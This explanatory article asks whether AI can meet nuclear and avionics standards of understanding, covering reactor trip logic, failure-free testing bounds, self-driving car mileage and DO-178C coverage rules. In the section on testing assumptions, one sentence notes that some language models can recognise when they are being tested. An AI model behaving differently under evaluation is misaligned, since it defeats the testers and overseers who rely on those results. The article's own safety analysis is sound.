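# Interpretable-by-design AI and the understanding that safety-critical engineering requires

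## What it means to understand an AI system

Automatic safety systems in nuclear plants and aircraft mostly follow rules that engineers wrote in advance. Developers instead build most modern AI systems by fitting them to examples, and they cannot explain in detail how the systems reach their answers. This difference matters most where a mistake can kill someone, as in the emergency shutdown of a reactor.

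High pressure in a reactor's cooling circuit can trigger an automatic shutdown, which engineers call a trip. The *AP1000 Design Control Document*, for a Westinghouse reactor, describes this function in one short paragraph. Four separate sensors measure the pressure, and if two of them read above a fixed limit, the protection system cuts power to the coils that hold up the control rods. The rods then fall into the core under their own weight and stop the chain reaction. Designers wrote this rule to meet the requirement that the cooling circuit must not burst.

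A neural network comes about differently. It is a long calculation that takes in numbers (the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, say), multiplies them by other numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple bend or cut-off, and hands the outcome to another layer of the same kind. At the start the weights are random and the output is useless. Training improves them. A program feeds in an example with a known answer, measures the error L, and works out for each weight w how the error would change if that weight moved a little. Then it nudges every weight in the direction that shrinks the error:

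w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η sets the size of the nudge. After a great many repetitions the engineers freeze the weights, and what they have is a trained model.

Engineers choose a neural network's training data, the layout of its layers and the measure of error, but training sets the weights, and nobody writes the steps that the finished network follows. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) similarly describes how the company's researchers design the rules for training its models, while the resulting behaviour depends on billions of connections that no human can easily read.

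The claim examined here is that AI should meet the standard of nuclear power and avionics: nobody should rely on a system in a dangerous role until its builders understand it well enough to show why it is safe. In Bello's *Paris AI Safety Breakfast #1* (2024), the computer scientist Stuart Russell suggested building AI on "principles that we do understand" as one way to meet this standard.

### Some terms

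A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or cause severe damage. Work on such a system starts from a specification, a precise statement of what the system must and must not do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) distinguishes specification, which defines the system's purpose, from verification, which assesses whether the system works as specified. Trained models often have a large set of examples instead of a specification, which leaves little to verify them against.

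A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. AI developers took the idea from older industries. For example, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) cites guidance from Australia's offshore petroleum regulator. Much of the benefit seems to come from having to write the argument out. *Correct-by-Construction Reactor Protection Systems* (Birla, Carte and colleagues, 2024) describes a research team that reorganized the evidence for a demonstration reactor trip system into a safety case. The team found gaps, mostly in the supporting evidence, even though the project's documentation was already unusually rigorous.

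A model is interpretable by design if its builders constrained it before or during training so that people can follow its computation. One such constraint, the concept bottleneck, makes the model express its prediction through named concepts. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model that a separate method produces after training, and it may not match what the model computes. Some post-hoc methods vary the inputs and measure how the output changes, while others train a second model to approximate the original's internal computation.

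*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) offers a test for distinguishing interpretability that is built into a model from explanations added afterwards. The test is to change the part that people can read and see whether the model's output changes. If it does, the model uses that part in its computation. But changing a raw weight can alter the output too, and raw weights aren't considered readable, so someone still has to establish that the part means what its label claims. Regulators have their own definitions of "explainability", which need not match either category.

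### Four senses of "understanding"

People who claim to understand a model may mean that they know how they trained it, know its internal mechanism, can predict its behaviour, or can prove something about it. People have one of these kinds of understanding without the others more often than one would expect.

The easiest thing to learn about an AI system is how it was trained. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students easily follow this code. Training then sets millions of weights, and a person can inspect every one of them and still be unable to say how the network tells a cat from a dog.

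Lillicrap and Kording argue that understanding needs a compact description, and that some tasks may not have one. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a short list of rules for playing Go at the highest level, and any short list leaves out rules that add a lot to playing strength. Recognising everyday objects seems more like Go, because it depends on so many arbitrary facts about the world. Lillicrap and Kording accept that someone may yet invent an intermediate language for describing trained networks. They also think that knowing the training recipe is very useful, since it lets engineers alter a system and build the next one, but this knowledge does not tell engineers what the present system will do.

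Knowing the mechanism means being able to say which parts compute what and how they combine to produce the answer. A circuit is a small part of a network that researchers have shown to carry out a particular behaviour. Researchers at OpenAI found one that closes a quotation in Python code with the matching quotation mark. The behaviour survived when they removed the rest of the model, and failed when they deleted the circuit's few connections. This is about as good as evidence of mechanism gets, but it concerns a tiny behaviour in a small model that they had trained specially for the purpose, and large parts of their models remained unexplained.

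People can predict what a system will do without knowing its mechanism. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) compares a black-box model to an oracle, because the only reasons to believe it come from outside, such as its having been right before. But a good record only covers situations that have already come up. Russell's example was the Go programs of 2024, which had ratings of about 5,200, against 3,800 for the best humans. Amateurs could still regularly beat them by exploiting certain groups of stones that the programs did not treat as groups. Knowing the mechanism doesn't guarantee prediction either. A meteorologist who wrote every equation in a weather simulation must still run it to get tomorrow's forecast.

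Finally, proof means showing mathematically that a system meets a specification for every input in a stated range. Engineers call this formal verification. A proof covers only what engineers include in their model of the system, and they may have left out something important. One method is model checking, in which a program works through every state the system can reach. Pakonen and Buzhinskii, who work on nuclear control systems, report that it has succeeded as long as engineers applied it only to the control logic. Earlier attempts to include hardware failures added so many states that checking took prohibitively long, a problem Pakonen and Buzhinskii's paper offers a way around. A proof also need not bring any insight. A program can work through a network's weights and certify a bound on its output without the owner learning why the bound holds.

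*Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) lists prediction, control and simplicity as measures of understanding that neuroscientists debate, and suggests that the best measure in AI is whether engineers become better at fixing systems and training new ones. That measure suits a product that can be repaired after a failure and returned to service. Ward's *Interpretability requirements*, guidance from a University of York programme on autonomous systems, distinguishes projects that may need to explain an accident after it happens from those that cannot allow the accident and so need to predict what the model will do.

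### The five questions

Flight controls and reactor protection belong with the projects that cannot allow the accident, and no single sense of understanding covers what their engineers need. The sections that follow therefore hold each kind of evidence against five questions. They are this reference's own way of comparing evidence, and no regulator's checklist:

1. What is each part for?
2. Which requirement does it serve?
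3. What will it do on inputs that nobody has tested?
4. How can it fail?
5. Who can check the answers independently?

We can answer them rather well for the pressure trip. *Reactor Protection System* (2008), a training chapter from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes a version with a limit of 2,400 pounds per square inch, about 165 times atmospheric pressure. The reactor trips when at least two of the four pressure readings are at or above that limit.

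Each part of the reactor's trip system has a purpose. Each of the four sensors feeds a comparator, which switches off when the reading reaches the limit. Six small relay networks, one for each pair of sensors, detect when both comparators in a pair have switched off. There are four sensors so that operators can test one while the others still protect against a single fault. A fault in a lone sensor could prevent a necessary trip, and if there were two sensors and either could trip the reactor, a fault in one could cause a needless trip. Requiring two out of three sensors to signal a trip protects against both kinds of fault, but testing a channel means putting it in the tripped state, so one more signal would shut the plant down. With a fourth sensor, operators can take one out for testing and still require two out of the remaining three.

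The trip must keep coolant pressure below the plant's safety limit during upsets expected at least once in the plant's life, such as a sudden turbine shutdown. Federal rules also require protection to be separate from ordinary control, so in this design the trip shares no sensors with the control system.

**Untested inputs.** Each of the four readings is either below the limit or not, which makes 2⁴ = 16 cases. Eleven of them trip the reactor and five do not, and an engineer can check all 16 on one sheet of paper. A pressure that has never occurred in any plant falls into the same case as 2,401.

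If the protection system loses all power, the reactor trips, because the design needs electricity to keep the rods up. The serious worry is that the circuit breakers will jam when the signal comes. In a risk analysis of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, upsets in which the reactor fails to trip accounted for 33 percent of the estimated frequency of core melt. The plant has since added a separate shutdown system that acts at 2,450 pounds per square inch and cuts the power at a different point. Even so, the list of failures may be incomplete. Birla and colleagues, of the NRC staff, call the logic of such systems simple but report that traditional hazard analysis methods do not find every engineering deficiency.

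**Independent checking.** Operators test the whole chain, from sensor to breaker, while the reactor runs. An outsider with the circuit diagram can trace the system's logic. The engineering firm Galois went further with *HARDENS*, a demonstration trip system for the NRC that links plain-language requirements to formally verified code and processor designs. Galois put the files online but marks them as unfinished.

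### A trained classifier in the same job

Suppose a team replaces the rule with a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. It takes the four pressure readings and outputs "trip" or "carry on". It has two inner layers of 64 units each and 4,545 adjustable numbers, which makes it very small by current standards. The team trains it on thousands of simulated accidents, and it gets every test case right.

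The only explanation for the value of the 2,017th number is that it helped to reduce the error. The limit of 2,400 appears nowhere in the file. The requirement shaped the network only through the labels on the examples, so anything the examples left out is also missing from the network.

Sensor faults are an obvious candidate. If all four sensors agree in every simulated accident, then "two of the four are over the limit" and "the average is over the limit" give the same answers throughout training and testing, so training does not favour either rule. If the true pressure then rises to 2,500 while one sensor sticks at 1,500, three readings are over the limit and the written rule trips the reactor. But the average is 2,250, which is under the limit, so a network that computes the average does not trip it. The engineers used four sensors so that one faulty sensor could not disable the trip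 in this way.

A post-hoc explanation might not help here. When the sensors agree, a tool that scores the importance of each input would give all four equal credit, whether the network averages their readings or applies the two-out-of-four rule. Outside reviewers could rerun the team's tests and get the same perfect score. The team could still list the ways the sensors, wiring and breakers can fail, but it would have no comparable list for the network.

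The comparison is a little unfair, because a network this small could probably be formally verified, which would answer the question about untested inputs. But the team would first have to write down the rule it wanted to prove the network against, and it could then use that rule instead of the network. Engineers use trained models for jobs where nobody can write the rule, such as spotting a pedestrian in a camera image, and those jobs have no table of sixteen cases to check the answer against.

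## What testing alone can show

When nobody can write the rule, the natural fallback is to test the trained system and count its mistakes. Engineers test safety-critical systems heavily, but they also study how the systems work, partly because this lets them learn more from each test. If they know how the reactor trip works, they can test it once just above the pressure limit and infer that it will also trip at every higher pressure. A tester who doesn't know the mechanism can't assume this and has only the number of trials and the number of failures. Those numbers support only limited conclusions, even when there are no failures.

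### The failure-free bound

Suppose a system fails with the same unknown probability p on every trial, and the trials are independent of one another. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p were large, a perfect record would be unlikely. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a perfect record would have only a 5% chance, so we solve (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, and so

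p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 trials without a failure, a tester can claim with 95% confidence that the system fails no more than about three times in a thousand. At 99% confidence, the limit rises to about 4.6 times in a thousand.

The same formula gives the required length of the test. To show that a system fails at most once in 10,000 demands, testers need about 30,000 demands without a failure. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) give this figure in the tables of *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*. To show at most one failure in a billion hours, testers need about 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of running a single copy.

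The billion-hour figure comes from aviation. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours as probably the most quoted requirement of its kind. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 airliners flying for 30 years would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure, and each airliner has many critical systems.

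### Butler and Finelli's calculation

Software doesn't wear out. A program with a design error gives the same wrong answer every time the same circumstances recur, so it may seem odd to speak of its failure probability at all. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, answer that the outside world supplies the inputs more or less at random, and the program fails whenever one of them lands on a fault. Butler and Finelli worked at NASA, and they had in mind control programs that run 10 to 100 times a second. If each input has a probability p of causing a failure and K inputs arrive every hour, the probability of at least one failure in t hours is

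P(t) = 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Kpt)

They took as their requirement a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than one failure in a billion hours. At ten inputs a second, p can then be no more than 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵. A program that only just meets the requirement would run for 10 billion hours, on average, before it failed. Testing several copies at once shortens the wait for the first failure in proportion:

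| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Even these times are too short to give a useful answer, because a test that stops at the first failure runs a very high risk of passing a bad system or rejecting a good one. Butler and Finelli add that such systems are so expensive that more than ten copies are rarely available.

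In practice, engineers repair the faults they find and test the program again. As failures become rarer, a reliability-growth model extends the trend to estimate how reliable the latest version is. Butler and Finelli applied such a model to published data from six programs. In the first, the fitted trend implied that each repair cut the failure rate to about a quarter of its previous value. If the trend continued, the program would meet the flight requirement after testers removed 23 bugs. But the twenty-third bug would cause a failure only about once in 100 trillion runs, so finding it would take about 340,000 years at a tenth of a second per run. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These estimates generously assume that the trend holds far beyond the data.

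Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in test data from a command and control system. By its 40th failure, the system had run for 22 times as long as its estimated mean time to the next failure. By its 130th, it had run for 70 times as long. Testers tend to find the frequent faults first, leaving the rare ones. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, a possibility that most growth models ignore or average out.

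Redundancy looked more promising. Four sensors protect a reactor against one broken sensor, so perhaps three programs, written by separate teams and put to a vote, would protect an aircraft against one team's mistake. If each version fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, then two or more fail together on about 3p² = 3 × 10⁻¹² of inputs. At one input a second, this is about one failure in 100 million hours. The approach was attractive because testers can establish a rate of one in a million for each version with only about three million runs.

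The versions may not fail independently. If independence isn't assumed, Butler and Finelli calculate, the chance of a system failure in any hour could be anything from zero to about one in a hundred. They cite an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this should happen even when the teams writing the versions never speak to each other, because some inputs are harder than others. If one version fails on an input, the input is probably difficult, so the next version is more likely to fail on it too.

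Testing also cannot rule out slight dependence between versions. Suppose that each version fails once in 100,000 hours and that two fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and engineers who took this as proof of independence would claim a failure rate about 300 times lower than the true one.

Separate versions still help. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, cite a reanalysis of the Knight and Leveson data in which three voting versions were five to nine times more reliable than one. That is a useful gain, but far smaller than the factors of thousands that independence seemed to promise. Networks trained on the same examples are probably even more prone to failing together. If trip classifiers had all learned to average the four sensors, voting among them would not help.

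### Systems that are slow or rarely used

The figure of a million years depends on the speed of flight control, and a slower system needs much less testing. If one test takes R hours, the expected test time is

D ≈ R · K · t / P

where P is the permitted chance of failure in a mission of t hours. A system that receives fewer inputs has fewer chances to fail, so it can afford a higher failure rate on each one, and testers can check a higher rate sooner. Butler and Finelli worked this out for the same ten-hour requirement, with each test taking a tenth of a second:

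| Rate of inputs in use | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per second | 114,000 years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 per day | 1.32 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

On these figures, sixteen days would be enough for a system that acts once a month. Butler and Finelli accept the result but think few of the systems they care about can benefit from it. Engineers can't make a flight-control program act less often just to make it easier to test. Programs that act rarely also usually do more work on each input, so a tenth of a second per test is optimistic, and testers need a way to judge whether each answer is right.

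A reactor protection system is a better candidate for testing alone. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, describe one that had to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. This target was modest because a simple secondary system without software provided backup. The utility had a simulator that could produce realistic demands, and 4,603 of them without a failure would give 99% confidence that the system met the target. If the system failed during the test, repairing it and repeating the same test would not be strict enough, because even a bad program will eventually pass if it gets enough attempts. Littlewood and Wright's rule therefore counts the failure against the repaired program, which must handle another 5,635 demands without error if the failure came on the 1,000th demand, or another 2,033 if it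 came at the end of the test.

So the objection that some systems can be tested enough is correct, at least for emergency systems, including trained trip classifiers, with modest targets and a trustworthy simulator. But if the simulator always makes the four sensors agree, a network that averages them will pass all 4,603 demands without being tested on readings that disagree. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observed more generally, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, that cheap computing had made enormous simulated tests feasible, and that the main doubt had shifted to whether the simulator and the program that marked the answers were right.

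### Miles for a self-driving car

A self-driving car makes decisions continuously, and the failures that matter most are very rare. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the RAND Corporation, applied the failure-free bound to it. If R is the probability of completing a mile without a failure and C is the confidence wanted, the number of failure-free miles needed is

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

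Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car's death rate is no higher, its developer would need 275 million miles of driving without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

That calculation assumes that nobody dies during the test. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. If the cars were only 5% safer, it would take 215 billion miles. More common events are much easier to measure. A developer could show that its cars match the human rate of reported injuries with 3.9 million miles without an injury, which the fleet would drive in about two months. Matching the rate of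 reported crashes would take 1.6 million miles without a crash, or about one month.

The number of years depends on the size of the fleet, and a company with thousands of cars in service would collect the miles much faster. But those miles would come from public use, and Kalra and Paddock asked what a developer could show before release. Driving records from cars in service are therefore a different kind of evidence.

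### What the arithmetic assumes

All these figures are valid only if the tests match the conditions of use, somebody notices every failure, and the system stays the same. Ladkin and Littlewood wrote their guidance partly for engineers who wanted to put operating hours into a formula without checking these assumptions.

Their first condition requires the mix of inputs in the test to be identical to the mix in use, not just similar. They give the example of a program with a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. The supplier's records leave that mode out because it has nothing to do with normal operation. If a customer's plant produces that combination now and then, the program will stop doing its job there, however good its record was elsewhere.

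This condition is the hardest one for learned systems to meet. Engineers use them for inputs too varied to list, such as street scenes, and a test fleet encounters only some of the situations that occur on the road. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) point out in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that self-driving cars also move to new environments while developers are still collecting the test data. Language models pose a further problem because some can recognise when they are being tested.

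**Noticing failures.** Without a written rule to check against, someone must judge a learned system's outputs one by one, which can be hard even in principle. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that either allows a car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. If the monitor brakes and nothing bad happens, the braking may have prevented a crash or been pointless, so analysts have to simulate what would have happened without it. Salako and Muhammad also studied logs that record each failure but not whether it was a needless intervention or a missed danger. They found that an assessor who tries to use such logs cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

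**Keeping the system fixed.** Daniels and Tudor say that any change to the software restarts the count, unless its developers can justify keeping the old data. Developers of ordinary software might argue that the change touched only one separate module. That argument is very hard to make for a neural network, because retraining can alter every weight. Growth models are meant for systems that change. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and Flynn, 2019) fits them to 51 months of data on how often human drivers took over from Waymo's test cars, and calls the method valuable for planning tests. The 2020 paper argues against using the trend as evidence of safety.

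Statistical testing also requires that nothing carries over from one run to the next, and a trained network can meet this requirement better than ordinary software. A frozen image classifier keeps no memory between pictures, whereas Daniels and Tudor describe a program whose internal counter works 65,535 times and then overflows. But successive video frames are nearly identical, so 30,000 frames amount to far fewer than 30,000 independent trials.

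Daniels and Tudor conclude that the conditions fail so often that confidence in many statistical models of software is misplaced. A program that mishandles 29 February, started on 1 March 2016, would have run for 35,040 hours without trouble by 28 February 2020 and failed the next day. The example is fair, and it makes a clean test record weaker evidence than the formula suggests, so it does not support relying on testing alone. Littlewood and Strigini reply to such critics that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone puts a number on it. They think that without probabilities, engineers have no good way to argue about which development methods lead to fewer accidents.

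### What engineers know beforehand

If testing can't supply enough confidence, the rest has to come from what engineers knew before the test. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper analyzes this with Bayesian statistics, in which a person starts with a degree of belief and revises it as evidence arrives. Someone who starts with no opinion and sees a system run for 1,000 hours without failure should give even odds that it will run for another 1,000. To expect a million failure-free hours after the same test, that person would essentially have had to expect them beforehand.

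They then ask what could justify so strong a belief. One possibility is the development method's track record. If a method has succeeded in all n projects that used it, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that the next project succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next project still has a one in twelve chance of failing. Mathematical proofs can contain mistakes, and they cover only what engineers put into the model. Builders of physical structures can add spare strength, but software fails on unusual combinations of events, and there is often no measure of stress to use in setting a safety margin. Combining all the evidence increases confidence, but by much less than the aircraft figure requires.

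So looking inside a system does not let engineers certify a failure rate of one in a billion either. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that engineers might build a system that reliable but would not know it until after a great deal of use. They advised designing systems so that no software needs to be that reliable. British nuclear guidance did this by never crediting safety software with better than one failure in 10,000 demands. They also advised putting the safety functions into simple, separate subsystems that people can analyse. In 2011 they added that careful development and proof are better treated as evidence that a system has no faults than as evidence for a particular failure rate.

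Later work by the same school tries to combine the two kinds of evidence without overstating either. A full Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate, which hardly anyone can honestly supply. People tend to pick a mathematically convenient curve, and when the test shows few or no failures, that choice can largely determine the answer. Conservative Bayesian inference needs less information. In Zhao and colleagues' application to self-driving cars, the assessor states a design goal ε for the failure rate, a confidence θ that the car meets it, and a lower limit on the failure rate any real car could achieve. The method then searches every set of beliefs consistent with those statements and reports the least favourable result.

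With no failures in n miles, the least favourable case is that a good car only just meets the goal and a bad one is only just worse than the required rate p. The confidence that the car meets the requirement is then at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

We can set p to Kalra and Paddock's human fatality rate and the goal to a hundredth of that. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the car meets the goal then needs about 69 million miles without a death to become 95% confident that it is at least as safe as a human driver. One who starts at 50% needs about 273 million, almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock found with no prior knowledge, and one who starts at 95% needs none. The method takes the assessor's prior belief as an input and doesn't test whether it was justified.

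Knowledge of how a system works internally enters the calculation through the confidence θ. For conventional systems, θ can come from rigorous verification and from the record of how many similar systems, verified in a similar way, later proved faulty. Zhao and colleagues observe that machine learning rules out most established ways of gaining this confidence. They look instead to the simpler safety subsystems that many developers build around the learned parts, which may only need to bring the car to a safe stop. Engineers might be able to build these without machine learning and verify them by ordinary methods. But such a subsystem has to detect when the car should stop, and if only a trained model can recognise a pedestrian in the road, the confidence has to come from something other than ordinary verification of the subsystem.

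## What aviation software rules require engineers to know

Aircraft makers trust software with functions whose failure could kill everyone on board, although no practical test could show that it fails less than once in a billion hours. Much of their confidence comes from a documented account of what the software is for, how it works and who checked it. ARP4754B, from the engineering society SAE International, describes how to produce that account for the aircraft and its systems, and DO-178C, from the US standards body RTCA, does so for the software inside them. Neither is a law, but *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, guidance from the European aviation regulator EASA, recognises DO-178C as a way to satisfy the certification rules if the developer meets every objective for the software's assigned level.

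### From severity to assurance level

Engineers start with the aircraft's functions, before anyone designs the software. Ground spoilers, for example, are panels on top of the wings that rise after touchdown so that the wings stop lifting and the brakes can grip. If the panels fail to rise, the aircraft needs more runway, but if they rise in flight, it may crash. Rushby (2011) points out in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* that unwanted actions are often more serious than a loss of function. Analysts therefore rate the effects of each way a function can fail, and the severity of those effects determines the assurance level. LDRA, a supplier of software-testing tools, explains in a briefing on the two standards that engineers then assign that level to the electronics and software that carry out the function.

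Rapita Systems, another supplier, lists the levels with their targets and the number of DO-178C objectives at each:

| Level | Effect of failure | Target rate per flight hour | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 69 |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 62 |
| D | Minor | May exceed 1 in 100,000 | 26 |
| E | No safety effect | None | 0 |

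The rates apply to a failure of the aircraft's function, such as spoilers rising in flight, whatever its cause. Rushby reconstructs the strictest rate with a rough calculation for a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10 million hours in total. If each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten potentially catastrophic failures, there are 100 such failures to prevent. To expect none of them during the fleet's life, engineers must make each one rarer than about once in a billion hours. Some fleets now have thousands of aircraft, but regulators have kept the same rate. They also forbid any design in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe.

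An objective is something the developer must show, for example that tests cover every low-level requirement. Developers must meet some objectives "with independence", which the software company Ansys explains as verification by someone other than the person who produced the item. More than two-fifths of the objectives at level A require independence, but only a handful at level D do. Level C has more than twice as many objectives as level D. Level A adds only two to those at level B, a stricter measure of test coverage and a check on machine instructions that engineers cannot trace to the source code.

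### One requirement from top to bottom

An invented example for the spoilers shows what the documents contain:

| Stage | Content |
|---|---|
| High-level requirement | Raise the spoilers only when the pilot has armed them and the aircraft is on the ground. |
| Low-level requirement | Set the deploy command to true if "armed" is true and either "weight on wheels" or "wheels spinning" is true. Otherwise set it to false. |
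| Source code | `deploy := armed and (weight_on_wheels or wheels_spinning);` |
| Object code | The machine instructions that a compiler produces from that line |
| Test | With the spoilers armed, weight on the wheels and the wheels not spinning, the command must be true. |

Getting from the first row to the second takes most of the engineering judgement, because someone has to decide how a computer can detect that an aircraft is on the ground. A lightly loaded aircraft sliding along a wet runway might produce neither signal. The software would then keep the spoilers down, as the low-level requirement specifies, and every later check would pass.

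The compiler can also introduce unexpected behavior, because it may turn one line of source code into several instructions. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) cites an estimate that tests that run every source statement of a good, logic-heavy program might run 75% or less of the resulting instructions. At level A, engineers must do extra verification on any compiler-generated instructions they cannot trace directly to the source.

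DO-178C requires traceability along the whole chain, in both directions. A reviewer traces each requirement down to the code and tests that serve it, and so finds anything the programmers forgot. The reviewer also traces each piece of code up to the requirement behind it. If a programmer adds "or test_mode" to the spoiler decision without being asked, so that mechanics can raise the panels in the hangar, the reviewer will find no requirement to link it to.

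If the reviewer misses the test mode, the team can still find it when measuring structural coverage, which is how much of the program's logic the tests have exercised. Engineers write the tests from the requirements. Since no requirement mentions a test mode, no test switches it on, and the coverage results show a condition that never affected anything. The team can delete the test mode or write a requirement for it. If they keep it, safety analysts must consider what would happen if it came on in flight. This process should reveal features like the maintenance mode in Ladkin and Littlewood's example.

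Hayhurst and colleagues warn against reading the untested code to write a test that runs it, because the tester will naturally take whatever the code does as the right answer. Tests written this way also cannot reveal that the code is missing a requirement.

### Testing whether each condition matters

At level C, the tests must run every statement in the program at least once. One test is enough for the line of spoiler code. At level B, every decision must also come out both true and false, which takes two tests. The spoilers could be armed in one and unarmed in the other, with weight on the wheels in both. A program that didn't check for weight on the wheels would pass both tests.

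Level A calls for modified condition/decision coverage, usually shortened to MC/DC. Here the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. If A stands for "armed", B for "weight on wheels" and C for "wheels spinning", the decision is A and (B or C). There are eight combinations of true and false, and four of them are enough:

| Test | A | B | C | Raise the spoilers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
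| TTF | True | True | False | Yes |
| FTF | False | True | False | No |
| TFF | True | False | False | No |
| TFT | True | False | True | Yes |

TTF and FTF differ only in A and have different outcomes, so A affects the outcome. Comparing TTF with TFF shows that B does too, and comparing TFF with TFT shows the same for C.

MC/DC generally requires at least n + 1 tests for a decision with n conditions, while trying every combination requires 2ⁿ. Hayhurst and colleagues report that in five level A systems from 1995, about four-fifths of the logical expressions had only one condition, but two had 36 or more. Trying every combination of 36 conditions at 100 tests a second would take nearly 22 years, whereas MC/DC might need only 37 tests.

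A smaller set of tests can miss mistakes that a larger set would catch. If the programmer misplaces the brackets and writes (A and B) or C, the faulty code still passes all four spoiler tests, and the tests achieve full MC/DC on it too. But this code raises the spoilers whenever the wheels are spinning, including just after take-off, even if the pilot never armed them. A fifth test, with only C true, would expose the error. A reviewer who compares the code with the requirement should also find it.

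MC/DC may be more useful for what it makes engineers write down. Rushby, in *Scientific Certification*, relays the view that its real benefit is to force highly detailed requirements. Engineers have to derive the tests from the requirements and yet exercise the logic of the code, so the requirements need nearly as many branches as the code has. (A neural network's code is mostly arithmetic with few decisions in it, so the measure reveals little there.)

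### What the rules leave out

DO-178C does not require developers to provide a mathematical proof or to state the probability that their software will fail. They may use proof in place of some tests, and Moy, Ledinot and colleagues report in *Testing or Formal Verification* that Airbus and Dassault Aviation found this cost-effective.

No objective requires any one person to understand the whole system. A team can answer the five questions together even if no member could answer them all. The hazard analysts know how a function can fail, the programmers know what their code is for, and independent checkers review both. But the rules do require somebody to specify the behaviour and trace it to the design. *AFE 87* (Redman, Ward and Carrico, 2020) explains that machine learning therefore needs new methods of assurance.

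Without a failure probability for software, the argument for the standards is incomplete. The targets for aircraft functions are failure rates, but the objectives for software all concern correctness. From level B to level A, the permitted failure rate falls by a factor of 100, and the software must meet two more objectives and undergo more independent checking. Nobody has shown that this extra work reduces the failure rate by that much. Rushby calls this a conundrum that has received "scant attention".

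Defenders can point to the service record. When Rushby wrote *Explaining Software Certification* in 2011, investigators had not attributed any crash in passenger service to a software error. Software had also made flying safer by enabling better ground-proximity warnings, which had largely ended accidents in which disoriented pilots flew sound aircraft into the ground. Such accidents had previously caused half of all aviation deaths. Rushby finds a similarly good record in trains and nuclear power, though perhaps not in medical devices.

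Aircraft software has also had less serious failures. In 2005, a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 manoeuvred without commands from its pilots. A software error had let its motion-sensing unit accept data from a failed accelerometer, according to New Electronics' *Meeting critical aerospace requirements with DO-178B*. Rushby guesses from incidents of this kind that recent aircraft software fails at least about once in 10 million hours. That rate is a hundred times the target for catastrophic failures, although most software failures are not catastrophic.

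Rushby's explanation of how checking for correctness could lower a failure rate builds on work by Littlewood, Strigini and others. It starts from the idea of perfect software, which would never cause a safety failure however long it ran. Nobody can be sure that a program is perfect, but more thorough checking can make it more likely. The chance of a failure on a given occasion is then limited by two factors:

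P(fails) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(fails, if imperfect)

Nuclear regulators in effect set the first factor to 1. They assume that the software has a fault and want enough testing to show that it still fails less than about once in 1,000 demands. Aviation regulators in effect set the second factor to 1, so they rely on DO-178C to make a fault unlikely. Rushby doubts that DO-178C can reduce the chance of a fault to one in a billion. But whole aircraft also undergo a great deal of testing, which plausibly brings the second factor below one in 1,000. Level A would then need to reduce the chance of a fault only to about one in 10,000 to match the failure rate he guesses. These estimates are rough, but they help explain the good record.

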